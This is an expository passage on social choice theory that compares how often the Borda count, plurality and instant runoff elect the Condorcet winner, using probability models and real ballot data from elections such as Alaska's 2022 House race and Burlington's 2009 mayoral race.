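One standard model, impartial culture, assumes that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three candidates, each of the six possible rankings has a one-in-six chance. The other model, impartial anonymous culture, assumes that every division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely, so a unanimous vote for one particular ranking is as likely as an even split among all of them.

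With three voters and three candidates, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways for the dice to fall, and 12 of them produce a cycle, or 5.6 per cent. But there are only 56 ways to divide three voters among six rankings, and two of those produce a cycle, or 3.6 per cent. In very large electorates the models give these figures:

| Three candidates | Every ranking equally likely | Every division equally likely |
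|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner exists | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| If so, the Borda count elects that candidate | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| If so, plurality elects that candidate | 75.7% | 88.1% |

We can check the first figure by hand. A has an even chance of beating B and the same chance of beating C, but the two results are related, because a voter who ranks A first or last votes the same way in both contests. The correlation between A's two margins is ⅓, so the chance that A wins both is ¼ + arcsin(⅓)/2π, or 30.4 per cent. Each of the three candidates has this chance of being the Condorcet winner, so the chance that there is one is three times as large, or 91.2 per cent.

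On the second model, *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (2011) gives plurality's exact success rate as 119/135. Changing Borda's scale of points would help very little, since the scoring rule that elects the Condorcet winner most often does so 92.5 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than Borda's, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012). Plurality elects the Condorcet loser in one election in 36.

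Adding candidates makes a Condorcet winner much less likely. When every ranking is equally likely, the probability that one exists is given in the second column below, using a formula from *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025). The other columns show how often each method puts two given candidates in the same order as the majority. This rate is easy to calculate, but it isn't how often the method elects the Condorcet winner. With m candidates, the rate is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ² is 2(m + 1)/(3m) for the Borda count and 2/m for plurality.

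| Candidates | A Condorcet winner exists | Borda order agrees on a pair | Plurality order agrees on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 89% | 80% |
| 4 | 82% | 87% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% | 72% |
| 10 | 51% | 83% | 65% |

The Borda figure never falls below 80 per cent, however many candidates stand. The plurality figure falls towards 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, because first choices contain less information about any given pair as the number of candidates grows.

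Neither model describes real opinion well. In the first, every ranking is equally likely, so a large electorate splits almost evenly on every pair and small chance differences decide the results. In an election the size of Alaska's in August 2022, with about 189,000 voters, a typical lead would be around 400 votes, but Nick Begich beat Sarah Palin by more than 37,000. The second model allows large leads but doesn't account for similarities between candidates. Under it, Palin's supporters would be equally likely to prefer the Democrat or the other Republican, whereas in Alaska those who named a second choice preferred the Republican by nine to one. Real opinion often lies roughly along a line from left to right, and Black had shown that cycles can't occur when it lies exactly along one.

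### What real ballots show

Real elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined ranked ballots and found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections. Foley and Maskin's primer in the Democracy Reform Primer Series cites a study that found one Australian mayoral race without a Condorcet winner.

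The result holds less reliably outside politics. Todd and Volić also found a Condorcet winner in only 74 per cent of 22,309 internet polls. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, and ties are common with so few voters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which includes motor races and city rankings, reports a Condorcet winner in 86 per cent of cases overall but in only 37 per cent of the city rankings.

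Many voters don't rank every candidate, which makes it harder to measure how often the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, found that 42 per cent of voters in 430 elections ranked only one candidate. In pairwise comparisons, the usual practice is to count a ranked candidate as beating an unranked one and to ignore ballots that rank neither. There is no equally obvious way to award Borda points on an incomplete ballot.

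In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) tested three variations of the Borda count on 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023. Of these elections, 419 had a Condorcet winner. The table shows how many points each variation gives the candidates when a ballot names only one of three and last place earns 1 point.

| Treatment | Points for the named candidate | Points for each of the others | Condorcet winner not elected |
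|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 3 | 1½ | 3.1% |
| Untreated | 3 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Modified | 1 | 0 | 5.5% |

The modified count is the one Emerson attributes to Borda. The averaged count, which Dummett proposed, is the best guide to the dispute between Borda and Condorcet because it keeps Borda's equality between points and pairwise votes, provided that a voter who ranks neither of two candidates counts as half a vote for each. It also never elects a Condorcet loser, as Fox and Bruyns prove, whereas the other two counts can. For example, in a two-candidate race in San Leandro, California, in 2018, Aguilar beat Thomas by 11,902 votes to 11,358. Thomas would have won under the untreated count, by 30,286 points to 30,226, because more of Thomas's supporters left the second line blank.

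The 3 per cent error rate understates how often the Borda count misses the Condorcet winner in close elections. In 228 of the 421 elections, one candidate had more than half the first places and was therefore the Condorcet winner, and the averaged count missed only one of them. It missed 12 in the other 191 elections, or about 6 per cent, which is still below the 10 per cent that the model of random rankings predicts.

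Calia and colleagues compared the Borda count with other methods in 452 single-seat political elections, 99.6 per cent of which had a Condorcet winner.

| Method | Elects the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 98.4% |
| Borda count | 95.6% |
| Plurality | 92.7% |

Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the next name on each. It elects the Condorcet winner more often than the Borda count does, even though it doesn't use most of the lower rankings. McCune and Wilson (2026) point out in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* that, with three candidates, instant runoff rejects a Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first-place votes, because otherwise the Condorcet winner reaches the last round and wins it. *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which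 summarises work on about 4,000 elections by the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD), also finds that instant runoff and Condorcet methods nearly always agree.

Several of these studies draw on the same public archive of American ballots, so they confirm one another less strongly than their number suggests. Surveys provide more independent evidence. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses polls taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries that asked people to rate parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings and placed unrated names last. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a majority cycle. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to match the electorate. Replacing missing ratings with the median rating made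 no real difference to how often cycles appeared.

### Elections where Borda and Condorcet part

The clearest real example is the 2022 election for District 6 of Alaska's House of Representatives. The Republican Sarah Vance won 4,960 of the 9,519 first-place votes. She was the Condorcet winner, beating the independent Louis Flora by 5,001 to 4,393 and another independent, Ginger Bryant, by 5,342 to 2,469. But Flora beat Bryant by a wider margin, 4,943 to 669, and this made him the Borda winner. Adding each candidate's pairwise votes, with half a vote to each of two candidates when a ballot ranks neither, gives Flora 11,352 points and Vance 11,259½.

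This matches the example of the three ABC and two BCA voters, with Vance as A and Flora as B. Most of Flora's supporters who gave a second choice named Bryant, which put Vance last on their ballots. The Borda result also depends on how blanks are treated, because 3,907 of Vance's supporters named nobody else. The averaged and modified counts elect Flora, while the untreated count elects Vance.

New York's 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president was closer and much larger. On the ballots that Fox and Bruyns print, Donovan Richards beat Elizabeth Crowley by 92,222 to 91,153, and both easily beat Jimmy Van Bramer. But Crowley wins on points under all three treatments, because she did better than Richards against Van Bramer.

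Baldwin's rule, which eliminates candidates by their Borda totals, can also miss a Condorcet winner when ballots are incomplete. Calia and colleagues found that the rule would have rejected James Bray in the 2007 election for president of the American Psychological Association, even though he beat every rival head-to-head. They gave unranked candidates no points, so the Borda totals no longer matched the pairwise votes.

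When there is no Condorcet winner, the Borda count can disagree with a method designed to resolve cycles. In the 2022 school board election for District 4 in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46, according to Todd and Volić. Minimax elects Hutchinson because his only loss was the narrowest of the three. The averaged and untreated Borda counts elect Resnick, while the modified count elects Hutchinson. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) also finds that the Borda winner depends on how tellers score incomplete ballots.

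### Burlington and Alaska

The two best-known failures to elect a Condorcet winner in recent American elections both happened under instant runoff. In the March 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, the Republican Kurt Wright received 2,953 first-choice votes, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss 2,586 and the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,063. Montroll, the Condorcet winner, was eliminated after two weaker candidates, and Kiss beat Wright in the last round by about 250 votes.

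Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 votes to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668 in head-to-head contests, according to Calia and colleagues. Montroll also leads on Borda points in their count, with 26,162 to 23,405 for Kiss and 23,046 for Wright. Fox and Bruyns get the same winner under every treatment. The city repealed instant runoff in 2010 and brought it back for council elections in 2021.

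Alaska's special election for the US House has already served as an example of strategic voting. The ballots in Fox and Bruyns allow a full count:

| First choice | No second choice | Second choice and votes | Second choice and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | 11,181 | Palin 27,165 | Peltola 15,488 |
| Palin | 21,177 | Begich 34,155 | Peltola 3,678 |
| Peltola | 23,650 | Begich 47,470 | Palin 4,699 |

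Begich had the fewest first-place votes, so instant runoff eliminated him, and Mary Peltola beat Palin by 91,307 to 86,175. But head to head, Begich beat Peltola by 87,989 to 79,497 and Palin by 101,304 to 63,709. (The source table lists 47,407 Peltola–Begich ballots, but the source's point totals imply 47,470.)

With last place worth 0, Begich's averaged Borda total starts with his head-to-head votes against Palin and Peltola, which add up to 189,293. Another 44,827 voters named only Palin or only Peltola, so they didn't compare Begich with the other. Adding half a vote for each of these voters brings his total to 211,706½, compared with 186,983 for Peltola and 167,299½ for Palin. Begich also wins under the untreated and modified counts.

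Reformers often cite these elections in favour of Condorcet's method, but they support Borda's equally well.

### Where governments use points or pairs

A few countries use point-based voting. Fox and Bruyns report that Slovenia uses the Borda count to elect the two members of parliament who represent its Italian and Hungarian minorities. In Kiribati, the legislature uses it to choose presidential candidates, and the public then votes by plurality.

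The Pacific nation of Nauru elects its parliament with the Dowdall system, which gives 1 point for a first place, ½ for a second, ⅓ for a third and so on. With three candidates, the value of a second place is a quarter of the way from that of a last place to that of a first, compared with half in the Borda count and zero in plurality voting. If three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA, the Dowdall system elects A, the Condorcet winner, while the Borda count elects B.

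No government is known to elect its officials by a Condorcet method today. Fox and Bruyns say they know of no political election that uses Copeland's rule, ranked pairs or the related Schulze method. Marquette, Michigan, is a rare precedent, but it dropped its version of Nanson's method in 1933.

### Ballots from another method

All these comparisons therefore take ballots that people cast under one method and count them under another. Foley and Maskin warn that this is safe only if voters would have ranked the candidates the same way under both. Many would have had a reason to rank them differently under the Borda count. Fox and Bruyns found that a losing candidate's supporters could have made their candidate win by leaving names off their ballots in 22 per cent of elections under the averaged count and 47 per cent under the untreated count. Organising enough voters to do this would often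 be difficult, though individual voters can leave lines blank on their own.

The blanks are hard to interpret. Someone who names only Palin may think the other two equally bad, know nothing about them, or be used to voting for one person. Under Condorcet's method, candidates would have a reason to ask rivals' supporters to rank them second or third, which might produce fuller ballots. The extra rankings could change both the pairwise results and the Borda totals.

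Surveys avoid some of this, because exaggerating to an interviewer can't win anyone a seat. But surveys, like ballots, cover only the parties and candidates that ran. Foley and Maskin think this may be the more serious limitation. Under the Borda count, a party might run several similar candidates, while a Condorcet method might attract moderates who now see no point in running.
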